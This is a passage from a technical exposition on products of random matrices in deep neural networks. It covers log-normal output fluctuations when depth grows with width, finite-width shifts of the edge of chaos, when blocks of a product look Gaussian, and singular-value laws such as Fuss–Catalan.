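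The mean exceeds the median because a few draws with a very large V contribute most of the mean. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives a simple example of the same effect. Suppose each layer multiplies a quantity, initially 1, by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. A typical sequence has about as many factors of each kind, and each pair multiplies the quantity by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the quantity typically shrinks with depth. The mean stays at 1 because of the few sequences with many more factors of 1.1.

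If V is log-normal, with log V distributed as N(−b/2, b), half of its mean comes from draws above e^(b/2). These draws occur with the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds √b. The threshold is e^(b/2) because weighting each draw by its value of V changes the distribution of log V to N(b/2, b), which has median b/2.

| L/n | b | Median of V | Draws that supply half of the mean of V | Excess kurtosis of an entry |
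|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 33% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 8% | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000045 | 0.0004% | 1.5 billion |

Higher moments depend on even rarer draws. For L = n, half of an entry's fourth moment comes from the roughly 1 in 430 draws for which V exceeds 20, so a simulation with a few hundred samples will usually underestimate the kurtosis. For L = 10n, even the variance is hard to estimate. It is exactly 1, but the average of 10,000 squared entries from independent draws will almost always be much smaller.

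The entries of a single product also remain dependent in this limit. By Nica and Ortmann's exact formulas, when L = n, the covariance between the squares of two entries tends to 6.4 if they share a row or column and to 1.7 if they share neither. At a fixed depth, the covariance for entries that share neither vanishes like 1/n².

With several inputs, the Gram matrix stays random. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026) study its limit for linear networks in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*. The limit is a random process in which L/n acts as time. For two inputs, the logarithm of the Gram matrix's determinant changes by a Gaussian amount with mean −3L/n and variance 4L/n. The determinant equals the product of the two values of V times 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two vectors in the last hidden layer. The two values of V contribute −2L/n to the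 mean, so log(1 − ρ²) falls by L/n on average. Orthogonal inputs therefore do not stay orthogonal. When L = n, their 1 − ρ² is typically around 0.37, so the vectors point in similar or nearly opposite directions.

### Other weights and ReLU

The factors of V are independent because a Gaussian matrix has the same distribution after any rotation. With other weights, a layer's factor depends on the direction of its input vector. Hanin and Nica proved that log V still has a Gaussian limit by using a central limit theorem for martingales, whose terms may depend on earlier ones.

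Their theorem covers products in which each hidden unit is independently on with probability p and otherwise outputs zero, with p = 1 for a plain matrix product. The weights of the later matrices have variance 1/(pn), which keeps the mean of V at 1. For a fixed input u of length 1 and hidden widths n_1, ..., n_(L−1), log V is approximately N(−b/2, b), with

b = (3/p − 1)(1/n_1 + ... + 1/n_(L−1)) + (μ_4 − 3)(u_1⁴ + u_2⁴ + ...)/(p n_1),

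where μ_4 is the fourth moment of the weights, rescaled to variance 1.

The formula comes from the variance that one layer adds. Let s be the weighted sum that a unit in the first layer computes from u. Its fourth moment is 3 + (μ_4 − 3)(u_1⁴ + u_2⁴ + ...). The unit contributes s²/p to the average if it is on and 0 otherwise. This contribution has mean 1 and mean square E[s⁴]/p. Subtracting 1 from the mean square and dividing by n_1 gives the first layer's share of b. In later layers the signal is spread over many units, so the sum of fourth powers is of order 1/n, and μ_4 hardly matters.

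For example, uniformly distributed weights have μ_4 = 1.8. For an entry of a matrix product, whose input has a single nonzero component, b is then 2(L − 1)/n − 1.2/n. The correction −1.2/n does not grow with depth and disappears in the limit.

The weights must be independent and symmetric about zero, with all moments finite, and no single value may have positive probability, which excludes random signs. The theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance between log V and the Gaussian by a constant times

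(1/n_1² + ... + 1/n_(L−1)²)^(1/5),

as long as b stays between two fixed positive numbers. With equal widths and L proportional to n, this is of order n^(−1/5), or about 0.4 at width 100 before the unknown constant. For Gaussian weights the true error is of order 1/n, so the general bound is probably far from sharp. A separate argument, which counts colliding paths, shows that the average of V^k is close to e^(k(k−1)b/2) for each fixed k.

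For ReLU, p = 1/2, so b = 5(L − 1)/n when the weights are Gaussian and the widths are equal. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives the matching limit for the output, which is a Gaussian times an independent log-normal variable whose logarithm has mean −5L/(4n) and variance 5L/(4n). This log-normal variable is √V, so the mean is half that of log V and the variance is a quarter. If depth grows faster than width, all even moments from the fourth on diverge.

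A ReLU network with L = n has a median V of 0.08 and an excess kurtosis of about 440. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, simulated 10,000 random ReLU networks with 500 layers at each of two widths. The histogram of one unit in the last layer was close to a Gaussian at width 10,000 but had heavy tails at width 500. The formula gives b = 0.25 at width 10,000 and b = 5 at width 500.

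### Three ways to take the limit

The limits in width and depth do not commute: the result depends on which of the two goes to infinity first.

If the width goes to infinity first, each entry becomes a standard Gaussian at every fixed depth, and letting the depth go to infinity afterwards does not change this distribution.

If the depth goes to infinity first, log V is a sum of independent terms with a negative mean. By the law of large numbers, log V divided by L converges to about −1/n, so V shrinks to zero roughly like e^(−L/n). Every entry then tends to zero, although its variance is exactly 1 at every depth and comes from increasingly rare, large values.

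| Order of limits | log V | Entry of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Width first, then depth | Tends to 0 | Standard Gaussian |
| Together, with L/n tending to t | N(−t, 2t) | Gaussian times √(log-normal) |
| Depth first, at fixed width | Tends to minus infinity, at a rate of about −1/n per layer | Tends to 0 |

The joint limit interpolates between the other two. As t goes to 0, the log-normal variable tends to 1, and as t goes to infinity, it tends to 0 in probability.

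The Lyapunov exponent of the product is the rate at which the logarithm of a vector's length changes per factor. In the 1960s, Furstenberg and Kesten proved that it exists for random matrix products. Since V measures squared length, the exponent for Gaussian factors is half the rate for log V, or about −1/(2n).

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, extended this law of large numbers to networks without biases that use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. They also proved that the logarithm of the length has Gaussian fluctuations of order √L. For Gaussian weights, they give a formula for the exponent at any width. The usual choice for such networks is He initialisation, which sets the variance of the weights so that the average squared length stays constant. With α = 0.1, the exponent is then:

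| Width | Lyapunov exponent | Typical change in length over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | e^(−82) |
| 8 | −0.188 | e^(−19) |
| 128 | −0.010 | e^(−1) |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | e^(−0.1) |

Their law of large numbers fails for plain ReLU. At a fixed width n, all n units in a layer output zero with probability 2^(−n), and without biases every later layer then outputs zero too. At width 10, the probability that this happens somewhere in the first 100 layers is 9 per cent, and in an infinitely deep network it is certain to happen.

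For leaky ReLU, Kogler and colleagues propose increasing the variance of the weights until the Lyapunov exponent is exactly zero. They trained networks with 60 layers of width 2 to fit a polynomial. After 10,000 steps, the median loss among the best 80 of 100 runs was 3.18 with He initialisation, about the same as for a network that always outputs zero. With the exponent set to zero, the median loss was 0.63.

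A larger weight variance removes the drift but not the fluctuations, because multiplying every weight by a constant shifts log V without changing its variance. When the Lyapunov exponent is zero, signals therefore explode in about half of very deep networks and vanish in the other half. Kogler and colleagues suggest drawing several networks and keeping the one whose output length is closest to 1. In the polynomial experiment, this reduced the median loss further, to 0.22.

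### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Gradients are also products of random matrices, so their lengths fluctuate in the same way. Applying the derivative of a ReLU network to a fixed direction gives a vector whose squared length, suitably scaled, is approximately log-normal with b = 5L/n. For L = n/10, this scaled squared length lies between 0.24 and 2.5 in 90 per cent of networks. For L = n, the range is 0.002 to 3.2.

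Vanishing is much more common than exploding at this scaling. For L = n, the squared length is below 1/100 in 17 per cent of networks and above 100 in fewer than 0.1 per cent. Increasing the weight variance to bring the median to 1 makes both probabilities about 2 per cent. The average squared length is 1 with the original variance, so checking only the average would not reveal the vanishing.

When layers have different widths, b depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the widths, so one layer of width 10 adds as much to b as ten layers of width 100. *Deep Neural Nets and Products of Random Matrices* (Nica, 2019) concludes that deep, narrow networks are the ones with exploding or vanishing gradients. The theorem concerns one fixed direction, whereas the largest singular value depends on the whole matrix because it measures the stretch in whichever direction is stretched most.

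### The edge of chaos at finite width

Gradient stability is closely related to how the distance between two nearby inputs changes with depth. In a very wide network, the variances of the weights and biases determine whether this distance shrinks (the ordered phase) or grows (the chaotic phase). At the boundary between the phases, called the edge of chaos, signals and gradients can pass through many layers without vanishing or exploding.

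Caesar calculates how this boundary moves at finite width. The logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs follows a random walk, as log V does. Its mean step is the infinite-width value plus a/n, where a is negative. For a linear network a = −1 and for ReLU a = −5/2, and both values agree with the drift of −b/2 above. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, a is about −1.7, so a tanh network of width 64 on the infinite-width boundary typically shrinks squared distances by a factor of 14 over 100 layers.

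Keeping the typical distance constant requires a larger weight variance. For tanh at this bias variance, the formula gives an increase of 7.9/n, or 0.12 at width 64, where simulations gave 0.14. From width 256 on, the formula and simulations agree within the statistical error. Gradients follow the same random walk. At width 64 on the infinite-width boundary, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 0.08 times its value at the output, compared with 0.83 times on the corrected boundary.

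The difference between typical and mean values explains why earlier results disagreed. Expansions for the average over many networks showed no shift of the boundary at order 1/n, while simulations showed a shift towards larger weight variances. Caesar shows that the mean distance is constant at a slightly smaller weight variance than in an infinitely wide network, because rare networks with growing distances dominate the mean. Simulations follow individual networks, most of which show the typical behaviour.

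The finite-width correction had little effect on training accuracy. Caesar trained tanh networks with 96 layers of width 64 on handwritten digits, using an initialisation rule that includes the correction. The mean accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a standard rule with weights of variance 1/n. But the same rule without the correction reached 89 per cent, a difference within the statistical error. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of bias variance and the scaling of the first layer.

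### Networks in which depth does not add error

The error grows with depth because each layer of a matrix product keeps all of the existing relative fluctuation in V and adds a new one. Orthogonal factors add no new fluctuation. A network can also damp the old fluctuations, or make the new ones smaller as the depth increases.

Biases can provide damping. Consider a linear network whose biases have variance 1 − C and whose later weights have variance C/n, with C below 1. Each layer replaces V by

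1 − C + C V Q,

where Q is a new chi-squared variable divided by n. The mean of V stays at 1, but each layer multiplies the previous deviation from 1 by about C. The variance of V levels off near 2C²/[n(1 − C²)] instead of growing with depth. For C = 1/2, the excess kurtosis of an output levels off at about 2/n, which is 0.02 at width 100 for any large number of layers.

The damping also removes almost all of the output's dependence on the input, although the output remains nearly Gaussian. For C = 1/2, the part of the output's variance that comes from the input halves at every layer, so about 0.1 per cent of it remains after ten hidden layers.

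Celli proves a similar result for one input, non-Gaussian weights and bounded Lipschitz activation functions such as tanh. If the weight variance (before division by n) is less than π/6 (about 0.52) times the bias variance, early layers' contributions to the error bound shrink geometrically, so the bound does not grow with depth. With Gaussian weights and a step activation function, the bound depends only on the width of the last hidden layer, because each unit's output depends only on the sign of its sum. The sum is positive with probability 1/2 whatever V is, so fluctuations in V do not reach the next layer.

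Without such damping, Celli's theorem for general weights and Lipschitz activation functions allows the depth to grow only like the cube root of log n, which permits about two hidden layers at width one million. For Gaussian matrix products, L/n tending to zero is enough, so this restriction comes largely from the method of proof.

A single output can stay nearly Gaussian even though the difference between two outputs does not. In a tanh network with biases on the edge of chaos, the variance of each unit's sum settles near a fixed value, and its fluctuations remain of order 1/√n at any depth. But the squared distance between two nearby inputs still follows Caesar's random walk, so at depths comparable to the width, the difference between their outputs is a Gaussian whose variance fluctuates strongly.

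Residual networks can reduce the fluctuations that appear when depth grows in proportion to width. Hayou and Yang study networks of width n and depth L in which each layer adds W φ(y)/√L to its input y, where φ is ReLU and the weights in W have variance 1/n. For one input, they prove that the distribution of any single unit converges to a Gaussian as width and depth go to infinity, at any relative rate. The error in 1-Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times (1/√n + 1/√L), and different units become independent. In simulations with 500 layers of width 500, the residual networks closely matched the predicted Gaussian, while plain ReLU networks of the same size had heavy tails.

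The linear version shows why the factor 1/√L helps. For a vector y of length 1, the squared length after one layer is

1 + (2/√L) y·Wy + |Wy|²/L.

The random number y·Wy has variance 1/n, so the middle term has variance 4/(Ln). The last term fluctuates much less. Over L layers, the variances add up to about 4/n, whatever the depth. The mean squared length grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L, which stays below e.

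A skip connection without this scaling does not prevent the accumulation. If each linear layer computes (y + Wy)/√2, the variance of the logarithm of the squared length grows by about 1.5/n per layer, compared with 2/n without the skip connection. For L = n, the result is still far from Gaussian. Nica conjectured in 2019 that convolutional and residual networks also have log-normal gradients, with a different formula for b. Hayou and Yang cite a proof that the outputs of another type of residual network behave log-normally when width and depth grow together, so the outcome depends on how strongly each layer changes its input.

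## Can the whole product be treated as a Gaussian matrix?

A p-by-q product is close to a matrix of independent Gaussians as long as its number of entries, pq, is small compared with the width n. A full n-by-n product has n² entries, which is far too many. Its singular values differ from those of a Gaussian matrix at every width, although any small, fixed set of its entries is close to Gaussian.

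### How large a block can be

The results so far fix a set of positions in the product matrix and then let n grow. Suppose instead that W_L has p rows and W_1 has q columns, where p and q may grow with n. Dependences that are negligible for a few entries can then add up, because the number of pairs and larger groups of entries grows faster than the number of entries.

For Gaussian weights, Li and Woodruff bound the total variation distance between the p-by-q product and a matrix of independent standard Gaussians. If every hidden width is at least as large as p and q, and the first and last hidden widths are equal, the distance is at most

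C [√(pq/n_1) + ... + √(pq/n_(L−1))],

where C is an absolute constant. With equal widths this is C(L−1)√(pq/n), so for a fixed number of factors the distance vanishes whenever pq grows more slowly than n.

In the other direction, they prove that the distance is at least 2/3 if

1/n_1 + ... + 1/n_(L−1) ≥ c^L / [max(p, q)^(1/2) min(p, q)^(3/2)],

where c is another constant. For a square block the denominator is p², so the two results agree up to constants. The block is nearly Gaussian if its side is much smaller than √n, and clearly not Gaussian if its side is much larger. At width 10,000 the change happens at a side of the order of 100.

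### The proof by random orthogonal matrices

Li and Woodruff use an older result that small blocks of a uniformly random n-by-n orthogonal matrix, multiplied by √n, are close to Gaussian. *Total variation approximation of random orthogonal matrices by Gaussian matrices* (Stewart, 2017) recounts its history. Borel showed in 1906 that a single entry becomes Gaussian as n grows. Diaconis and Freedman proved the same for k entries of one row or column jointly if k is small compared with n. For ten entries at n = 1,000, their bound on the total variation distance is 0.013. Jiang showed that a square block is close to Gaussian if its side is small compared with √n, and that this condition is sharp. Stewart, and independently Jiang and Ma, extended the result to every p-by-q block with pq small compared with n. According to *Fisher information approximation of random orthogonal matrices by Gaussian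 matrices* (2025), Jiang and Ma also proved that the distance does not vanish if pq is proportional to n.

For two Gaussian factors, the argument of Li and Woodruff has four steps.

1. Write W_2 = UΣQ, where U is a p-by-p orthogonal matrix, Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and Q is a p-by-n matrix with orthonormal rows. Multiplying the Gaussian matrix W_1 by Q gives a p-by-q matrix X of independent standard Gaussians, which is independent of U and Σ. The product is then UΣX.

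2. Replace X with √n times a p-by-q block of a random orthogonal matrix. This changes the distribution by at most order √(pq/n) in total variation, and multiplying by UΣ cannot increase the distance.

3. The orthogonal block has the same distribution as Q'Z, where Q' is a random p-by-n matrix with orthonormal rows and Z is an independent random n-by-q matrix with orthonormal columns. The product is now √n UΣQ'Z, and UΣQ' has the same distribution as W_2.

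4. A Gaussian matrix times an independent matrix with orthonormal columns is again Gaussian. So √n UΣQ'Z is exactly a p-by-q matrix of independent standard Gaussians.

The only error comes from the replacement of X.

With three factors, the same replacement removes the middle matrix. We decompose W_3 as before and write W_1 as a matrix Z with orthonormal columns times a q-by-q matrix, so W_2 enters the product only through QW_2Z, a small p-by-q Gaussian matrix. Replacing QW_2Z with a block of an orthogonal matrix gives a product with the same distribution as W_3W_1. Each further factor adds at most another error of order √(pq/n).

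This does not mean that W_2W_1 is itself close to a Gaussian matrix. It is n-by-q, so it has at least n entries, which is too many for a Gaussian approximation. It behaves like a Gaussian matrix inside the longer product because W_3 combines its n rows into only p.

### Telling a product from a Gaussian matrix

To prove the converse, Li and Woodruff need a quantity whose typical values differ between the two cases. For a p-by-q matrix X they use the trace of (XᵀX)², which is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Written out, it is the sum of

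X_ij X_ij' X_i'j' X_i'j

over all rows i and i' and all columns j and j'. If the two rows differ and the two columns differ, the four entries are the corners of a rectangle. Their product averages zero for independent Gaussians, but 1/n for a product of two matrices.

For independent standard Gaussians, the trace has mean pq(p + q + 1). With L factors, it increases by about

(L − 1) p(p − 1) q(q − 1)/n.

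Li and Woodruff calculate the mean recursively, adding one factor at a time. This gives the same rectangle cumulant, v/n, as Nica and Ortmann's exact solution. They bound the variance with the Poincaré inequality, by which the variance of a function of independent standard Gaussians is at most the average squared length of its gradient. Their bound grows exponentially with L, so the converse is useful only for a fixed number of factors.

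A heuristic count of the rectangles shows why pq must be compared with n. The block contains about p²q²/4 rectangles. In a Gaussian matrix, the product of the corners has mean 0 and variance 1, and different rectangles are uncorrelated, so the sum over all rectangles has a standard deviation of about pq/2. For two factors, each rectangle has mean 1/n, which shifts the sum by p²q²/(4n). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about

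(p²q²/4n) / (pq/2) = pq/(2n).

With L factors it is about L − 1 times as large. The count uses the noise of the Gaussian matrix and ignores any extra fluctuation in the product, so it is not a proof.

Suppose someone sees one square block and has to guess whether it comes from a two-factor product of width 1,000 or from a Gaussian matrix. If the sum over rectangles is roughly Gaussian in both cases, they would be right about 51 per cent of the time for a 10 × 10 block, 60 per cent for a 32 × 32 block, and 99 per cent for a 100 × 100 block.

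The same count suggests that the distance below the threshold is of order pq/n, smaller than the √(pq/n) in the theorem. For the 10-by-10 block, this estimate is about 0.02, while √(pq/n) is 0.32 before multiplying by the theorem's constant. Li and Woodruff's bound is larger because they first bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence by a constant times pq/n, then take a square root to convert it into a bound on total variation.

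### Blocks that are not square

When p and q differ, Li and Woodruff's theorem leaves a range of widths unsettled. For a 2,500-by-100 block, the product is nearly Gaussian at widths far above 250,000 and not nearly Gaussian at widths far below 50,000 (both up to constants), but the theorem doesn't cover the widths in between. If one side is much longer than the cube of the other, the converse, which rules out near-Gaussian products at small widths, does not apply because its condition would require a width below the longer side.

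The gap comes from the choice of test. The trace also contains terms in which the two rows or the two columns coincide, and these measure row and column lengths. In an elongated block, the fluctuations of these lengths are much larger than the signal from the rectangles. Even for a 100-by-100 block at width 1,000, the trace differs by only about 1.7 standard deviations between a two-factor product and a Gaussian matrix, while the sum over rectangles alone differs by about 5.

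Brennan, Bresler and Huang (2021) had closed the gap for two factors a few months earlier, in *De Finetti-Style Results for Wishart Matrices*. They proved that the total variation distance tends to 0 if n is much larger than pq and to 1 if n is much smaller, however different p and q are. They study a Gaussian matrix times its own transpose, but a block of that product whose rows and columns come from separate groups is itself a product of two independent matrices. Their test combines the rectangles with centred terms for single entries and for pairs in the same row or column. If one side of the block stays bounded, they instead use the average squared entry in one row along the longer side.

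Their proof of closeness also starts by fixing W_1, so that the p rows of the product are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance G, the Gram matrix of W_1. Let q be the shorter side. Someone who knew W_1 could detect the difference between G and the identity once pq² is comparable with n, so a separate bound for each W_1 proves closeness only when n is much larger than pq². For a 100-by-100 block, such a bound covers only widths far above a million, although widths far above 10,000 are enough.

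An observer who sees only the product does not know in which direction the Gram matrix G deviates from the identity I. Brennan and colleagues account for this by comparing two independent draws of the Gram matrix, G and G'. The distance is small if (p/2) tr[(G − I)(G' − I)] is usually small. The trace sums about q² terms of size 1/n with random signs, so it is of order q/n, and the whole expression is of order pq/n. Rare draws of W_1 would make the relevant average infinite, so the proof discards them first.

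With three or more factors, the p entries of a single column are √V times independent standard Gaussians. The average of their squares fluctuates by about √(2/p) because of the Gaussians and by about √(2(L − 1)/n) because of V. If p is much larger than n, the second fluctuation dominates and distinguishes the product from a Gaussian matrix. For wider blocks, the rectangle count suggests the same threshold, but the theorem of Brennan and colleagues covers only two factors.

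The number of entries is not the only thing that matters. Brennan and colleagues also consider an observer who sees each entry of an N-by-N block with probability f, independently. Apart from extremely sparse samples, the threshold for the width is then of the order of

N²f² + N^(3/2) f + N f^(1/2).

The three terms come from rectangles, pairs of entries in the same row or column, and single entries. For a sample of about 100,000 entries scattered over a 1,000-by-1,000 block (f = 0.1), the threshold is of order 10,000, because few rectangles have all four corners in the sample. A solid square block with the same number of entries has a threshold of order 100,000.

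### Singular values of the full product

Now let every factor be n by n, and divide the product by √n, so that each entry has variance 1/n. The squared singular values then have mean 1 for any number of factors. Their mean square, which is the mean fourth power of the singular values, depends on the number of factors. For Gaussian weights it is

- 2 + 1/n for one matrix,
- 3 + 3/n + 3/n² for a product of two, and
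- L + 1 in the limit for a product of L.

The extra 1 for two factors comes from the rectangles. The trace contains about n⁴ terms with two different rows and two different columns, and each of them averages 1/n before the rescaling. Dividing four entries by √n contributes a factor of 1/n², and averaging over n singular values contributes another 1/n. In total,

n⁴ × (1/n) × (1/n²) × (1/n) = 1.

Each rectangle's cumulant goes to zero as n grows, but the number of rectangles grows fast enough that their total contribution does not. With L factors, each cumulant is about (L − 1)/n, so the rectangles together contribute L − 1.

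A random orthogonal matrix shows the opposite effect. Its entries, multiplied by √n, also become Gaussian, but all its singular values equal 1, so their mean fourth power is 1 instead of 2. Because different rows are exactly orthogonal, the product of the four scaled entries at the corners of a rectangle averages about −1/n, and the rectangles together contribute −1 to this mean.

One draw is usually enough to distinguish a product of two Gaussian matrices from a single Gaussian matrix. At width 100, the mean fourth power of the singular values averages 2.01 for a single matrix, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across draws, and 3.03 for a product of two.

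The full distribution of the squared singular values has a limit too. For one matrix it is the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

√((4 − x)/x)/(2π) for x between 0 and 4.

For a product of L matrices, the limiting distribution of the squared singular values is the Fuss–Catalan law. Its k-th moment is the binomial coefficient "(L + 1)k choose k" divided by Lk + 1, so its second moment is L + 1. When L = 1, the moments are those of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

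The upper end of the Fuss–Catalan law is (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value* (Nait Saada and Naderi, 2024) shows that for Gaussian weights the largest squared singular value converges to this number, so no squared singular value remains outside the limiting range. The proof bounds the average k-th power of the largest squared singular value by n times the k-th moment of the whole distribution. If k is a large multiple of log n, the k-th root of n is close to 1, and the k-th root of the moment is close to the upper end.

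| Number of factors | Mean fourth power | Mean sixth power | Largest singular value | Product of the factors' largest singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 2.60 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 22 | 3.08 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 176 | 5.34 | 1,024 |

The largest singular value grows only like the square root of the number of factors, because successive matrices usually stretch different directions the most.

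### Asymptotic freeness

Free probability turns this observation about directions into a method of calculation. Let τ(A) be the trace of an n-by-n matrix A, divided by n. Two large random symmetric matrices A and B are asymptotically free if the eigenvectors of one are, in effect, randomly oriented relative to those of the other. Formally, let each factor be a polynomial P in A or in B, minus τ(P) times the identity. Then τ of any product whose factors alternate between A and B must tend to zero as n grows.

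For two factors, let A = W_1W_1ᵀ/n and B = W_2ᵀW_2. The mean fourth power of the singular values is τ(ABAB). Both matrices have τ = 1 and τ of their square equal to 2 in the limit. Writing A = I + A' and B = I + B' and multiplying out gives

τ(ABAB) = 1 + τ(A'²) + τ(B'²) + terms that tend to zero = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

If A and B had the same eigenvectors and independent eigenvalues, the mean fourth power would be 2 × 2 = 4. In general, multiplying by another free factor B with τ(B) = 1 adds τ(B²) − 1 to the mean fourth power. Each Gaussian matrix therefore adds 1, which gives L + 1 again.

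The same rule applies to the derivative of a ReLU network at initialisation because, by Hanin and Nica's result, we can treat whether each unit is on as an independent coin flip. With C = 2, each squared diagonal entry is in effect 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each ReLU layer also adds 1. With L weight matrices and L − 1 ReLU layers, the mean fourth power is 2L. For ten matrices this is 20, compared with 11 for the pure product.

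Other activation functions require more care, because the diagonal matrices of slopes depend on the weights, while the standard theorems about freeness assume that they do not. Pastur and Slavin (2020) prove in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks* that, at fixed depth, the singular values still have the same limiting distribution as if the slopes were independent of the weights. They require the activation function to be bounded and to have a bounded, continuous derivative, as tanh does. The dependence has no effect in the limit because the slope at a unit depends on the n weights leading into it only through one weighted sum, which involves only one of the n directions in which those weights can vary.

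Their theorem also shows that the singular-value law is universal, meaning that it holds for weights with any distribution that has mean zero, the right variance and a finite fourth moment. The limit holds with probability 1, so a single wide network is enough to see it.

### Many factors

As the number of factors L grows, the singular values spread over many orders of magnitude, so roots are needed to see a limit. In *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, Hanin and Jiang (2025) prove that the squared singular values, each raised to the power 1/L, are distributed almost uniformly between 0 and 1 when L and n are both large, regardless of their relative size. When n is large enough, the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of these values and the uniform one is at most of order 1/√L.

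The uniform law comes from looking at volumes. A random n-by-n matrix with entries of variance 1/n multiplies the squared volume spanned by k orthonormal vectors by a factor with mean

(n/n) × ((n − 1)/n) × ... × ((n − k + 1)/n).

The last factor is smaller than 1 because only the part of the k-th vector's image that is orthogonal to the other k − 1 images adds volume. After L matrices, the squared volume is roughly the L-th power of this product. For large L, the k vectors that the full matrix product stretches most give nearly the same growth rate per matrix as k vectors chosen in advance. The squared volume is therefore close to the product of the k largest squared singular values. Dividing the result for k by the result for k − 1 shows that the k-th largest squared singular value is roughly ((n − k + 1)/n)^L. The L-th roots of these values are therefore roughly (n − k + 1)/n, which are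 evenly spaced in k.

In a product of 100 factors of width 100,000, the excess kurtosis of an entry is only 0.006, so single entries are very close to Gaussian. But the median squared singular value is roughly 2^(−100), or 10^(−30), compared with about 0.65 for a single Gaussian matrix. The product shrinks most directions almost to zero, and a small fraction of them keeps the mean squared singular value at 1.

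Earlier work found the same uniform law by taking either the width or the number of factors to infinity first. The order of the limits matters for a single entry, where log V has fluctuations of order √(L/n). But raising a singular value to the power 1/L divides its logarithm by L, which makes such fluctuations negligible.

Hanin and Jiang assume that the weights have mean zero, finite fourth moments and a bounded probability density. The density assumption is unusual for a universality theorem, but it is necessary for very long products. If the weights are random signs, for example, each factor has a tiny but positive probability of having rank one. If L grows exponentially with n², such a factor can appear somewhere in the product, which then has rank at most one.

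The spacing between neighbouring singular values does depend on L/n. *Local Statistics of Singular Values for Products of Truncated Unitary Matrices* (Gu and Liu, 2025) proves this for blocks cut from random unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones. Earlier work had shown it for complex Gaussian matrices. If L/n tends to zero, neighbouring singular values repel each other as in a single random matrix. If L/n tends to infinity, the logarithm of each singular value has Gaussian fluctuations around its own position that are much smaller than the gaps between positions. If L/n tends to a positive constant, the spacing follows one of a family of distributions between these two extremes.

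## What changes when the same matrix is used twice?

All the products so far had independent factors. Applying the same Gaussian matrix W twice gives WWx, whose coordinates are still Gaussian in the limit. Applying W and then its transpose gives WᵀWx, which contains a copy of x that independent factors would not produce.

### A matrix followed by its transpose

Let W be an n-by-n Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/n, and let x be a fixed vector whose squared coordinates average 1. Writing w_1, ..., w_n for the columns of W, coordinate i of WᵀWx is

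|w_i|² x_i + the sum over j ≠ i of (w_i·w_j) x_j.

The squared length |w_i|² has mean 1 and variance 2/n, so the first term tends to x_i. Once we fix w_i, the second term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian, with variance |w_i|²(n − x_i²)/n, which tends to 1. In the limit the coordinate is therefore x_i + g, where g is a standard Gaussian.

Yang (2020) uses this example in *Tensor Programs III* to show why reusing a matrix needs care. If an independent matrix replaced Wᵀ, the coordinate would tend to g alone. The error from assuming independence does not shrink with width. In the limit, the squared coordinates of WᵀWx average 2, while the independence assumption gives 1.

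The copy of x in WᵀWx comes from the diagonal entries of WᵀW. After multiplication by √n, these entries are close to √n, with fluctuations of variance 2, while any fixed finite set of entries above the diagonal converges to independent standard Gaussians, as before. At width 100, the scaled diagonal entries are about 10, and the others are mostly between −2 and 2. Each row has only one diagonal entry, but it contributes about as much to WᵀWx as the other n − 1 entries together.

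The transpose also stretches most in the directions that W has stretched most, so the largest singular value of WᵀW is 2 × 2 = 4 in the limit, compared with 2.60 for two independent factors.

### The same matrix twice, without the transpose

Any fixed, finite set of entries of W², multiplied by √n, converges to independent standard Gaussians. For example, the entries of the top left two-by-two block are sums over k of W_ik W_kj, with i and j equal to 1 or 2. When k > 2, the weights W_ik lie in the first two rows and the weights W_kj lie below them, so the two groups share no weights. These n − 2 terms therefore have exactly the same joint distribution as the corresponding terms in a product of two independent matrices. The other two terms in each sum are of order 1/√n after the rescaling, so they vanish in the limit.

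The whole matrix W² still differs from a product of independent factors. The product W_ij W_ji occurs in both the i-th and j-th diagonal entries of W², which gives them a correlation of 1/(n + 1). This correlation is negligible for one pair of entries, but the roughly n²/2 pairs together affect the trace. The trace of W² has mean 1 and variance 2 at every width, whereas the trace of a product of two independent matrices with the same scaling has mean 0 and variance 1.

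### Conditioning on the first use

Suppose we have computed y = Wx and want to multiply by W or Wᵀ again. What do we now know about W? Each coordinate of y is the inner product of one row of W with x. It fixes the component of that row along x and, because the weights are Gaussian, leaves the perpendicular components as random as before. Given x and y, W therefore has the same distribution as

y xᵀ/|x|² + W̃P,

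where W̃ is an independent copy of W and P removes the component of a vector along x. For any vector u that depends on W only through y, this gives

Wᵀu = (y·u/|x|²) x + P W̃ᵀu

Wu = (x·u/|x|²) y + W̃Pu.

In both lines, the earlier multiplication determines the first term, and the second term is fresh Gaussian noise. P removes only one of n directions, so its effect on a single coordinate vanishes as n grows.

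Setting u = y in the first line gives the opening example. The coefficient |y|²/|x|² tends to 1, so WᵀWx is x plus fresh noise. In the second line, the coefficient x·y/|x|² is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, or about 0.03 at width 1,000, so the forced part of WWx disappears as the width grows.

With an activation function, the second coefficient can stay nonzero in the limit, because u = φ(y) may have a substantial inner product with x. The coordinates of Wu are still Gaussian in the limit, because the forced part is a multiple of y, which is itself Gaussian, but they are correlated with the coordinates of y. If the second multiplication uses Wᵀ instead of W, the forced part is a multiple of x, which can have any distribution.

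### Backpropagation

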